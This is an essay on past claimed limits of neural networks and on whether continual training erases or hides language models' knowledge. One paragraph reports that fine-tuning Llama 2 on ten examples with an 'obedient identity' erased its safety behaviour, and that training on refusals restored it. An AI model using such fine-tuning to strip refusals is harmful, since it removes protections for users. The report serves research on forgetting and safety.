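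In one run, a network trained by Rumelhart and colleagues learned XOR in 558 sweeps through the four input patterns. Only two of their hundreds of runs got stuck. They also trained networks on parity (whether the number of active inputs is odd), which Minsky and Papert had discussed at length because the most similar inputs need opposite answers. A network with four inputs and four hidden units solved it after 2,825 presentations of each pattern, by learning to count the active inputs. Yves Chauvin, a student, found that XOR took about 245 presentations with two hidden units and about 120 with 32, an early sign that a network with more units than it needs can be easier to train.

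In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved theorems about the limits of single-layer networks and guessed that extending the approach to multiple layers would be fruitless. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams refuted that guess 16 years later. They could not guarantee that their training method, backpropagation, would always work, but they found that it nearly always did in practice. The theorems about single layers remain true. Papert (1988) complained that people had read the book as a proof that the whole approach was dead, when it had shown much less.

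In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert still predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale, because they would get stuck in local minima (settings that no small change improves), need extremely large weights and learn too slowly. Experiments on four-bit problems were too small to test this prediction, but the large networks of the 2010s later showed that it was wrong.

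### Learning across long gaps in time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, updating its state at each step from the previous state and the new input. In principle it can retain information for any length of time, but engineers found in the early 1990s that such networks learned short-range patterns and missed long-range ones.

The trouble comes from how backpropagation calculates the effect of an input 100 steps ago on the current error, which is by multiplying 100 derivatives, one per step. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, a follow-up to the main paper on the subject, attributes the whole problem to this product. If each derivative is 0.9, the product is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. For an input ten steps back, it is 0.35, over 13,000 times as large, so training adjusts the network almost entirely to recent events. If each derivative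 is 1.1, the product over 100 steps is nearly 14,000. Researchers call these two cases vanishing and exploding gradients.

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) gave a reason why simply setting every factor to 1 would go wrong. They wanted a network that could store a bit of information for any length of time, resist noise in its input, and learn in reasonable time. They proved, under an assumption about how the network stores the bit, that gradient descent becomes very inefficient if the network does the first two.

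Their smallest example shows why. A single unit feeds its own output back to itself, so its total input at step t is aₜ = w · tanh(aₜ₋₁) + hₜ, where h is the outside input and tanh squashes any number to between −1 and 1. With w = 1.25, the starting value in one of their experiments, and no outside input, aₜ settles at about +0.89 or −0.89, and its sign stores one bit.

Near either resting point, each step multiplies any small deviation by about 0.62. This protects the bit, because a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to 0.06 at the next step and almost disappears within ten. But the gradient measures how much a small change at the start would alter the end, so it shrinks by the same factor at each step, to about 0.00007 after 20 steps. If the factor were above 1, the gradient would no longer vanish, but disturbances would also persist, and a small one could eventually flip the bit.

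The general theorem covers any system that stores information in a "hyperbolic attractor", a state or set of states that nearby states converge towards. The experiments were consistent with it, as training rarely succeeded when Bengio and colleagues lengthened the gap that the single unit had to bridge. They also compared six training methods on three small problems, and the three methods based on backpropagation all got worse as the gap grew. Simulated annealing, a kind of guided random search, did well on all three problems but took about ten times as long as the other methods.

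These tests were weaker evidence than they looked. On the problem of telling two sequences apart, the best of the six methods needed 6,400 training sequences, but guessing the weights at random later solved it in an average of 718 tries with one network design. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi also wrote that training was increasingly inefficient, not impossible, and that starting with short sequences helped where the problem allowed it.

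Three years later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, reported a network that could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Hochreiter had analysed the decaying gradient in 1991, before the theorem. The network's central component is a memory cell that adds to its old contents instead of transforming them: cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ, where g is the new material and i is a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input and state. The old contents pass from step to step with what *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes as a fixed weight of one, so multiplying by that weight a thousand times does not shrink them.

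The theorem of Bengio, Simard and Frasconi was correct, but it assumed that a memory must correct disturbances by holding its contents in an attractor. The LSTM cell doesn't use an attractor. Noise that enters the cell stays there, but an input gate close to 0 keeps most of it out. Later versions added a forget gate, which multiplies the old contents so that the network can learn to discard them. This gate also shrinks the gradient, but if it averages 0.99, over a third of the gradient survives 100 steps.

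*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) later proposed clipping for exploding gradients, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit. Networks without loops had a version of the same problem, because a signal passing back through 100 layers is also multiplied 100 times. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) credits the ReLU, a unit whose derivative is exactly 0 or 1, with fixing the problem in those networks, but warns that ReLUs can easily make gradients explode in recurrent networks.

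Residual connections gave deep networks a shortcut much like the memory cell's. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, Kaiming He and colleagues (2015) added the input of each group of layers to its output, so the layers only had to compute a correction. The derivative of each block is then 1 plus the derivative of the correction. If the correction's derivative is 0.01, a hundred blocks multiply the gradient by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Without the shortcuts, they would multiply it by 10⁻²⁰⁰. The team trained a 152-layer network this way.

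Attention shortened the path that errors travel during training. Bengio was one of three researchers who introduced it to machine translation in 2014, and in 2017 *Attention Is All You Need* presented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which uses no recurrence. An attention layer scores how relevant each earlier word is to the current one, then averages their representations, weighted by the scores. An error at word 1,000 can therefore reach word 1 in a single step, where a recurrent network would need 999. But the layer has to compare every word with every other, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Some of the trouble with long context windows today is therefore the old problem of long sequences in a new form, the amount of computation they require.

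*Recurrent neural networks* (2024) argues that vanishing and exploding gradients are not the only difficulty in training these networks. As a network's memory gets longer, its output also becomes more sensitive to small changes in its weights. For example, a state that keeps a fraction λ of its old value at each step and adds an input of 1 settles at 1/(1 − λ). Raising λ by 0.0001 moves that value by only 0.01 when λ is 0.9, but by 111 when λ is 0.999. A training step that is safe for a network with a short memory can therefore disrupt one with a long memory, even when gradients neither vanish nor explode. Still, researchers no longer cite the 1994 result as a reason why networks can't use distant information, so in that practical sense the limit has been overcome.

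### Large networks and the variance problem

Minsky and Papert's point about prior structure came back in statistical form in 1992. Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat, in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, started from an identity that nobody disputes. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, on a different sample of data each time. Its expected squared error on new cases is then

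error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between a model's average prediction and the true value, variance is how much its predictions vary from one training sample to the next, and noise is randomness in the data that no model could predict. Suppose the true value is 10. A rigid model that predicts 7, 8 and 9 on three samples has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 0.67. A flexible model that predicts 6, 10 and 14 has no bias but a variance of 10.67, so its average squared error is larger.

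Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat argued that a network flexible enough to learn almost anything would have so much variance that it would need impractically many examples. Their solution was to build the right structure into the network beforehand. They supported their argument with statistical theory and experiments on artificial data and handwritten digits, and judged the networks of their day "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning".

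Many people concluded from this that as a network grows, its error on new data should first fall and then rise, because a large network fits the noise in its training data along with the pattern. By this reasoning, a network big enough to fit every training example exactly should do very badly on new data.

In 2016, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, showed that standard image networks could fit training sets with completely random labels. The same designs did well on new images when the labels were real, even though they were able to memorise the whole training set. In 2018, Brady Neal and colleagues measured bias and variance directly as they widened their networks and found that both could fall. They called the evidence for the 1992 claim about network size "shaky".

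In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias-variance trade-off* (2019), Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal described a pattern they named double descent. As they made models larger, the test error fell, rose to a peak around the size at which the model could just fit all its training data, and then fell again. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in modern networks that year, most clearly when they mislabeled some of the training data.

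Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n examples with normally distributed, unrelated inputs, the model has p weights, and the noise in the data has a variance of 1. When several sets of weights fit equally well, training picks the smallest. The noise then adds p/(n − p − 1) to the test error if p is less than n − 1, and n/(p − n − 1) if p is greater than n + 1. For 100 examples this gives:

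| Weights | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

When there are about as many weights as examples, there is almost only one way to fit the noise, and it often requires huge weights. With 1,000 weights there are countless exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise so thinly that it does little harm. The table leaves out bias, which can grow in this region because the model also shrinks some of the signal. Whether the total error ends up below its first low point depends on the data and the model.

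The 1992 bias-variance identity still holds, but the expectation that variance must keep rising with model size was wrong. That claim was 27 years old when double descent was named. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog et al., 2020) traces the error peak to work on small models published in 1989, three years before the claim, but few people connected the peak to the claim for three decades.

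Later work also overturned the conclusion about machine perception, but only part of the argument about data. Networks learned to recognise images and write prose after their developers found far more examples than anyone in 1992 could have used. Designers also kept building structure into networks. Convolutional networks, for instance, treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat had said that a general learner would need an enormous amount of data. They were about right for language models, which train on trillions of tokens, but wrong to think nobody would be able to supply that much.

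### Systematic composition

The remaining case began as a philosophical argument. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a property they called systematicity. A system of symbols explains it easily, since both thoughts have the same parts in a different order and the same rules apply to both. In a neural network, they argued, the two thoughts are just two patterns of activity. It is as easy to train a network to handle only one of them as to handle both, so the network's design doesn't explain why people who can think one can always think the other.

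They allowed that a network might be wired to run a symbol system, as a computer's circuits do. In that case, they said, the symbols would explain the thinking and the network would be a detail of the hardware. This makes the claim hard to test, because a network that composes perfectly could count either as a refutation or as a network running a symbol system.

Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) introduced SCAN, a set of tasks that networks could clearly fail. In SCAN, a network must turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When Lake and Baroni picked the test commands at random, their best overall network scored 99.8%. When they trained it on the single command "jump" and all the longer commands for other verbs, it scored 0.08% on longer "jump" commands such as "jump twice". On commands that needed longer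 action sequences than any in training, it scored about 14%.

A person who knew "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" would have no trouble with "jump twice". The network failed, but its design may not have been the reason. SCAN has only a handful of verbs, and "jump" appeared only by itself in training, so little in the data showed that it worked like the other verbs. In 2022, Arkil Patel and colleagues found that standard networks, with no new machinery for handling symbols, did almost perfectly on this part of SCAN after simple changes to the training data, such as including many more verbs.

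Lake and Baroni themselves answered this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) by training a small transformer directly for the skill. They gave it a long series of puzzles, each with a new made-up language. Each puzzle included a few examples, such as nonsense words paired with coloured circles, and the network had to interpret new combinations. After training, it could do this for new languages without further changes to its weights. People given this kind of puzzle chose the systematic answer about 80% of the time, and the network matched them closely, including in the kinds of mistakes. It also got nearly all of the "jump" commands right, but it still failed on outputs longer than those in its training.

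There are good objections to treating this result as conclusive. The practice and test languages all came from one family, so the network may have learned to solve little beyond that family of puzzles. Its failure on longer outputs is consistent with this. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also reply that the training produced the systematicity and the architecture still didn't guarantee it. That seems to me a correct account of their 1988 argument, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know what networks can learn to do.

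In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues had a language model break each SCAN command into simpler ones and solve them in order. With 14 worked examples, it scored at least 99% on every version of the test, including the one with longer outputs. The same model scored 16% when asked to reason step by step without this decomposition. However, people had written the examples that showed the model how to break up a command. SCAN had also been public for years by then, so a model trained on a large part of the web may have seen it.

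Papers from 2025 still disagree about whether networks can learn to compose. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Tim Woydt and colleagues argue that meta-learning of Lake and Baroni's kind works only in a very narrow setting, if at all, and that no network has yet learned to compose as people do. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug find that ordinary networks learn to combine parts in new ways as data and model size grow, if the training tasks cover enough of the possible combinations. In both accounts, success depends on what the training covered, so the papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Going into 2026, the question had therefore shifted from whether networks can compose at all to how far beyond their training they can do it.

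### What gave way

| Claim | Years | What gave way | How far it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding layers to perceptrons is a dead end | 1969–1985 | The training method, then scale | Fully; the single-layer theorems stand |
| Gradient descent can't efficiently learn long-range dependencies | 1994–1997 | An assumption about how a network stores information | Fully in practice; the theorem stands |
| Large, flexible networks need impractically many examples | 1992–2019 | Scale, and the assumption that variance keeps rising with size | In part; they still need a great many |
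| Networks lack systematic composition | 1988–still disputed | The test, and the training data | In part |

The claim with the most proof behind it was overturned fastest. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi stated their assumption so precisely that others could see which part of the design to change, and a design that violated the assumption appeared within three years. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no theorem, and their claim has lasted longest, partly because people can't agree on what would refute it. Sutskever's remark about generalisation is closer to theirs, because it describes a real weakness but doesn't identify a step in an argument that an engineer could try to invalidate.

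Of the ways past limits were overcome, scale may be the hardest to apply to continual learning. Developers got around the variance problem by collecting more data, and networks learned to compose after training on a wide range of examples. A model learning one person's taste in video editing can't get a trillion examples of it. It could, however, train on many other jobs first and become good at learning new ones, much as Lake and Baroni's network became good at learning new languages. Whether that would work depends on how different the new job could be from the ones it had trained on.

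## Limits that lasted, and how far the historical record can guide a forecast

Other claimed limits have held. Mathematicians have proved that no learning method works on every problem and that gradient training can't find certain simple rules. They also have strong reasons to think that a transformer can't do some calculations in one pass. Since 2013, engineers have tried and failed to stop tiny changes to a picture from fooling image networks. Anyone who argues that continual learning will be solved because earlier limits fell should also consider these cases.

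### No free lunch

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, every learning method does equally well on average over all possible problems. Suppose a method has seen some examples with yes-or-no labels and must guess the labels of two new ones. There are four ways to label the pair. Whatever the method guesses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so it averages one out of two. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) derives that with k possible labels, any method's average error is (k − 1)/k, which is 90% for ten labels. In another version of the theorem, every learning method has some task on which it will probably do badly although a different method does perfectly.

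Both versions are true, but almost none of the problems in that average come up in practice. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure how orderly data is by the length of the shortest program that can reproduce it. If you toss a coin for each of 1,000 labels, the chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter than the list can reproduce it is less than one in 500,000. Real labels are far more orderly, and they used trained networks to greatly compress the labels of standard image collections. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into images, and networks designed for photographs still learned from them.

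A method that prefers simple patterns can do well on most problems people care about. Similarly, a proof that no network can keep learning from every conceivable sequence of tasks would matter little in practice.

### Hidden parities

The parity problem is more troubling because its rule is simple. Each input is a row of zeros and ones, and the answer is whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. The learner isn't told which positions count. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks that were big enough to represent the answer. The networks learned more slowly as the inputs got longer, and at around 30 bits they did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training.

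Gradient training works by small improvements, but in this task an almost correct rule scores no better than guessing. Suppose the answer is the parity of the bits at positions 1, 2 and 3, and a network uses only positions 1 and 2. It answers correctly only when bit 3 is zero, which happens half the time. Every wrong set of positions scores exactly 50%, so the score doesn't show whether the network is getting closer to the right set.

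For d bits there are 2ᵈ possible sets, or about a billion when d is 30. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, for any network design, the part of the gradient that depends on the correct set has an average squared size of at most G²/2ᵈ, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights.

The data contains enough information to find the positions. Each example is a linear equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations can find them from roughly as many examples as there are bits. That method uses each example exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that gradient training instead relies on averages, which reveal almost nothing about the positions here.

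Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that choosing the positions in advance doesn't help an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Even for the parity of all the bits, the number of training steps grows exponentially with the number of positions that count. An LSTM, however, can learn the parity of all the bits, and people have contrived networks in which gradient training carries out the equation-solving method.

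Small parities are easy to learn, which is why Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams succeeded with four bits. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), the effort needed to learn a parity that depends on k of n positions grows roughly like nᵏ. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions out of 50, and about 126 trillion ways to choose 25.

Large parities also become easy to learn if someone breaks the task into smaller steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the rule in a single gradient update if training also supplies the parities of smaller groups of bits. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), which still takes the original limit as given, trains a model in stages that each add one bit.

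Few jobs are like this. A half-right video edit is better than a bad one, and Dwarkesh Patel can tell his editors so.

### One pass through a transformer

A transformer runs through its layers once for each token it produces. A layer can do many calculations at once, but it needs the previous layer's output before it can start. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can carry out for each token, however long the input is.

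Suppose someone rearranges five cups a thousand times and asks where each one ended up. You could follow the moves one by one, but it would be quicker to have helpers combine all the moves in pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one rearrangement is left. This takes ten rounds for a thousand moves and twenty for a million. If each layer of a network does one round, a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few once the sequence of moves is long enough.

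*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit of this kind for transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits. If the number of digits can grow with the input, the limit depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that making the layers wider is no practical help, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input's length. Adding a few layers each time the input doubles would probably be enough.

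Writing out the steps avoids the problem. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every move, each new token comes from a new pass through the model that can read the earlier tokens. Li and colleagues proved that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit with T logic gates can. In their experiments, shallow transformers that wrote out steps could combine long series of rearrangements, while transformers that didn't needed a great many layers or failed. The number of steps has to grow with the size of the problem, though. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a number of steps proportional to the input's length adds real computational power, but a number that grows only with the logarithm of the length adds little.

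The difference also shows up on ordinary problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a language model with six billion weights scored 20.6% on school maths problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it didn't.

The theorem is still true, and the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) treats it as a current limit on single passes. Developers worked around it by no longer requiring the answer in one pass. Dario Amodei's hope that long contexts can make up for fixed weights would also work around a limit without removing it.

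### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network misclassify it (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*). They found one for every network and every picture they tried, and it was usually too small to see. One network classified a series of altered pictures as ostriches. Another network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Networks trained on entirely different examples also misclassified many of the adversarial images.

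The best-studied defence is to include such images in training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained this way. The most robust one on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, got 75.28% right under attacks that may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. It got 93.6% right on unaltered pictures, about six points below the best ordinary network's 99.5%. The defence still fails on a quarter of the attacked pictures, but an ordinary network tested in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) scored 0% under the same kind of attack.

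Salvatore and colleagues suggest a geometric reason. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Real pictures of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the images that an ordinary network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060. Nearly every picture is therefore close to an image the network would classify as a cat.

Part of the gap came from a fault in the test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that people also scored only about 90% on altered pictures, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer matched their original labels. The best network still scored about 15 points below people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that closing the gap by scale alone would take 10³⁰ operations, a thousand times as many as Ryan Greenblatt expected the largest training runs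 to use soon.

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small changes "largely unsolved". They think the equivalent problems for language models are worse, partly because people can't agree on what counts as a successful attack.

### Counting the claims that held

People retell the story of *Perceptrons* because the pessimists were wrong. A limit that holds tends to become textbook material, so it rarely comes up when someone lists past predictions. To see how much this matters, consider an invented example in which researchers announced 20 fundamental limits, of which eight have fallen, four have held and eight are still open.

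| Claims counted | Fallen | Total | Share fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overturned ones | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| All settled ones | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| All, with open ones counted as standing | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| All, if half the open ones fall later | 12 | 20 | 60% |

There is also a bias the other way, because a weakness that someone fixes within months is rarely called fundamental first, so the easiest limits are left out. Nobody has a complete list from which to work out the real share of limits that were overturned. Counting the four cases above with the four overturned ones gives one half, but all eight are famous, so that figure means very little.

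Vague claims make the count even less certain. The claim that networks can't learn parity, for example, is false for four bits but true for 30, unless someone supplies the intermediate steps. The claim that networks can't compose has also fallen only in part. If three of the eight fallen claims in the table had fallen only in part, a strict scorer would count five out of 20, or 25%.

A forecast also depends on which past limits are compared with continual learning. Catastrophic forgetting resembles adversarial examples in that both were first found in experiments, without proof that they were unavoidable, and adversarial examples are still a problem after 13 years. But it also resembles vanishing gradients, which took only a few years to overcome, in that researchers understand how it happens. Both comparisons are reasonable, and a forecaster who chooses between them after deciding on an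 answer will learn nothing from the record.

### What 37 years of forgetting tell us

Catastrophic forgetting has been a research problem for 37 years, and a crude rule uses that age to forecast how much longer it will last. If we are observing the problem at a random point in its lifespan, it has an even chance of lasting at least another 37 years. Its chance of lasting at least another six, to Patel's date of 2032, is 37/(37 + 6), or 86%.

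The rule treats all years alike, which is its main weakness. For most of those 37 years, nobody had a large pretrained model to test, and no company was losing money because its model forgot things. McCloskey and Cohen's network had almost no earlier knowledge to build on. The classical problem also assumes that most old data is gone, although a company can often save some. Researchers may have spent decades testing small models on a harder problem than the one companies face.

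Adversarial examples show that a bad test and a real difficulty can exist together, since correcting for the mislabelled pictures removed only part of the gap. The same could be true of forgetting. Forgetting should shrink as models grow, with the tasks and training unchanged, if small models are the cause, and it should shrink when developers keep a sample of old data if the test is the cause. If forgetting persists after both changes, the length of time it has gone unsolved is good evidence that the problem is hard.

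Until then, the problem's age is weak evidence about whether companies will find something good enough to sell, because they have only recently had much reason to try. It is stronger evidence against achieving human-like learning, which, according to Patel, people have sought for most of a century.

### A prior and some questions

The record supports a modest prior that a weakness nobody has proved unavoidable will shrink, and that engineers will often get round it before they remove it. It can't supply a date. Three of the overturned claims lasted anywhere from 3 to 27 years, which is no help in choosing between Amodei's 2029 and Patel's 2032. It is more useful as a source of questions to ask about any claimed limit:

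- Has anyone proved it, and from what assumptions? A design that breaks one of them may escape the limit, as the LSTM did.
- Does it apply to problems people have? The no-free-lunch theorem mostly concerns problems they don't.
- Does it limit the network alone or the whole system around it? Written steps got transformers past a limit on single passes.
- Could a person pass the test? On the altered pictures, nobody could have scored 100%.
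- How quickly does the failure shrink with scale? Robustness improves as networks grow, but far too slowly for scale to be enough.
- What does the way round it cost, and does the cost keep rising? A company might accept a fixed loss of six points of accuracy. It might not accept a method that makes every new task more expensive to learn than the last.

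## Whether new training erases old knowledge or makes it hard to reach

When a model scores worse on an old task after training on a new one, the new training may have destroyed what the model knew, or the model may still have the knowledge but no longer use it. The difference matters because engineers might restore lost access with a small repair, or avoid losing it by training more carefully, but they would have to recover destroyed knowledge from saved data or some other source.

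### How to look for surviving knowledge

One test is to retrain the model briefly on part of the old task and see how quickly or how fully its performance recovers. Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory similarly in the 1880s, by measuring how much less practice he needed to relearn lists he could no longer recite.

Fast relearning doesn't by itself show that the old knowledge survived. The two-weight model that forgot task A while learning task B gets A right again after one example, but so would a new model with both weights at zero. Researchers therefore have to compare the model with one that never learned the task, or test it on material they left out of the retraining. The second check is very strong for arbitrary facts, because learning half of a group's birthdays doesn't help a model predict the other half. It is much weaker for a skill like arithmetic, where practice on some problems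 helps with the rest.

The other test, probing, leaves the model unchanged. Researchers feed it examples from the old task and record its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. Then they train a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum, to predict the right answers from those numbers. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) report in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* that such classifiers often solve old tasks that the model itself no longer solves.

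A successful probe shows that the activations contain useful information, but the classifier may have learned part of the old task itself. A network that has never had to recognise cats may still respond to fur and pointed ears, and a classifier could learn to recognise cats from those responses. Probing the network before it learned the old task would show how well the classifier can do without that training. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that can't be extracted with a weighted sum.

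Changing the prompt takes less work than either test. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues restored performance on old tasks by giving the model part of a correct line of reasoning and, separately, by adding a meaningless suffix to the instructions. The suffix result is better evidence that the old knowledge survived, because partial reasoning may give away some of the answer.

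### Facts that disappear and come back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest relearning test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer, and trained a new language model on the biographies of 100,000 of them. Then they taught it to answer questions about the same people, which added no new facts. Finally, they trained it on 20,000 people who were not in its earlier training data.

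Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps. To test whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. Copies from the end scored 96%, up from 11% before the retraining, so about 85 of the 89 points the model had lost were still recoverable.

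Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the model had lost its "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question. They saw something similar in a released model, Llama 2 with seven billion weights. Training it on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%. Further training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%.

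In the biography experiment, the model had learned the surviving facts during 80,000 steps of initial training. The result may not apply to facts learned later in a few quick updates, which a model learning on the job would need to keep. Keeping the old knowledge usable is also difficult. Mixing a fifth of the old questions into the new training kept accuracy at 77%, and freezing the lowest layers kept it at 44% at most.

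Palit and colleagues worked out why old facts can vanish so fast. They split the possible answers to each question into two halves. For example, people in group A came from one set of cities and people in group B from another. After training a small transformer on both groups, they trained it on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, even though group A never reappeared in training, and then declined slowly.

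The collapse happens because the network's internal representations of questions about hometowns are similar and share a component. If that component has strength α and the average error signal on the new facts is δ, training moves each old representation h at a rate of about −αδ, so every old fact shifts in the same direction, towards the new answers. Suppose the right answer for someone in group A is Boston, with a score of 5, and no other city scores above 3. If the shift adds 4 to every city in B's half, a city there that scored 3 now scores 7, and the model gives the wrong answer. But Boston still has the highest score in its own half, and subtracting the shift would make it the model's answer again.

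The recovery comes from normalisation, a standard step that rescales each representation to a fixed length. Because that length is fixed, the part that identifies an individual shrinks as the shared shift grows. At first this helps, because the model's predictions about the new people are wrong anyway. Once the model has learned the new people, the shift suppresses correct information, so training reverses it, which also makes the old facts accessible again. Meanwhile, each new fact slightly changes the old facts most similar to it. These changes differ from fact to fact and accumulate, causing the final slow decline that Palit and colleagues call erosion.

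They tested this explanation by subtracting the shared shift from the transformer's outputs, which removed the collapse and left only the erosion. When they drew the new answers from both halves, however, there was no collapse to reverse, and the model really did forget both groups, slowly and from the start.

Palit and colleagues taught new facts to the one-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, a language model already trained on ordinary text. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, the model's recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. It did not recover when the model learned which companies make which real products. They think the kind of product hints at the kind of company, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old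 facts, though the model lost some of the new ones. Removing a random direction had no effect.

The result comes from one model, and invented people differ from real products in other ways too. If the explanation is right, it is a problem for learning on the job, because what people learn at work is much more like the products. A model that is good at picking up patterns in new material may be especially likely to make its old knowledge hard to reach.

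### Words the new data rarely uses

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found a different cause when a model trains on text with an unfamiliar vocabulary. A language model ends with a table that has a row of numbers, called an output embedding, for each token it can produce. The model multiplies its internal state h by each row to score that row's token, then turns the scores into probabilities. Each training step pulls the correct token's row towards h and pushes every other token's row away from h in proportion to the probability p that the model gave that token.

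Suppose a model trained mostly on English now trains on Korean text. The row for "harbour" is never the correct one, so every step pushes it away. The pushes are tiny because p is tiny, and they would do little harm if the optimiser left them that way. But most developers use an optimiser called Adam, which sets the size of each weight's step to

η · |m| / (√v + ε)

where m is the weight's average recent gradient, √v is the gradient's typical size, and ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If the pushes always go the same way, |m| and √v are about equal. With both at 5 × 10⁻⁸, the step is 83% of full size, even though the gradient is minute. English words that the Korean text never uses therefore drift a long way.

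The remedy is to raise ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output table alone, which cuts that step to 0.05% of full size. Han and colleagues tried this on eight models, training each on 40 million tokens of Korean and measuring how much worse it became at predicting its old kinds of text. In the seven models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, the change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without slowing the learning of Korean. The smallest model, with 160 million weights, broke down at its usual learning rate, but at a lower one the change removed 73.2% of the forgetting. The low end of the seven-model range is uncertain. The 410-million-weight model's figure was 43.8% with three training runs but 32.7% with six, because the change barely worked in two of the six.

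How much a model forgot depended heavily on the vocabulary of the new data. In the 410-million-weight model, about 34% of the tokens in the old text were rare in a set of mathematical writing, and training on that set did little damage. For Korean, the share was 63% and the damage was about 15 times as great. When the new data was English instructions with familiar words, the same fix removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting in the three models tested. Most of the forgetting in this case came from the body of the network, where the new learning took place in the same weights.

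Han and colleagues also tried to undo the drift after training, but this recovered less than 5% of the lost performance. They think the rest of the drift includes adjustments that protect old abilities, so removing the harmful part leaves those adjustments with nothing to correct. This result may not conflict with the single-direction repair by Palit and colleagues, because the two teams edited different parts of the network after different kinds of training. The failed repair also doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone. Nobody retrained these models on a little English to see how quickly they improved, which would have been the obvious test.

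### When the model is full

Some forgetting must be actual erasure, because a network can store only a limited amount. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of this limit from that of poor training by training models to keep their old behaviour and measuring how much they still forgot.

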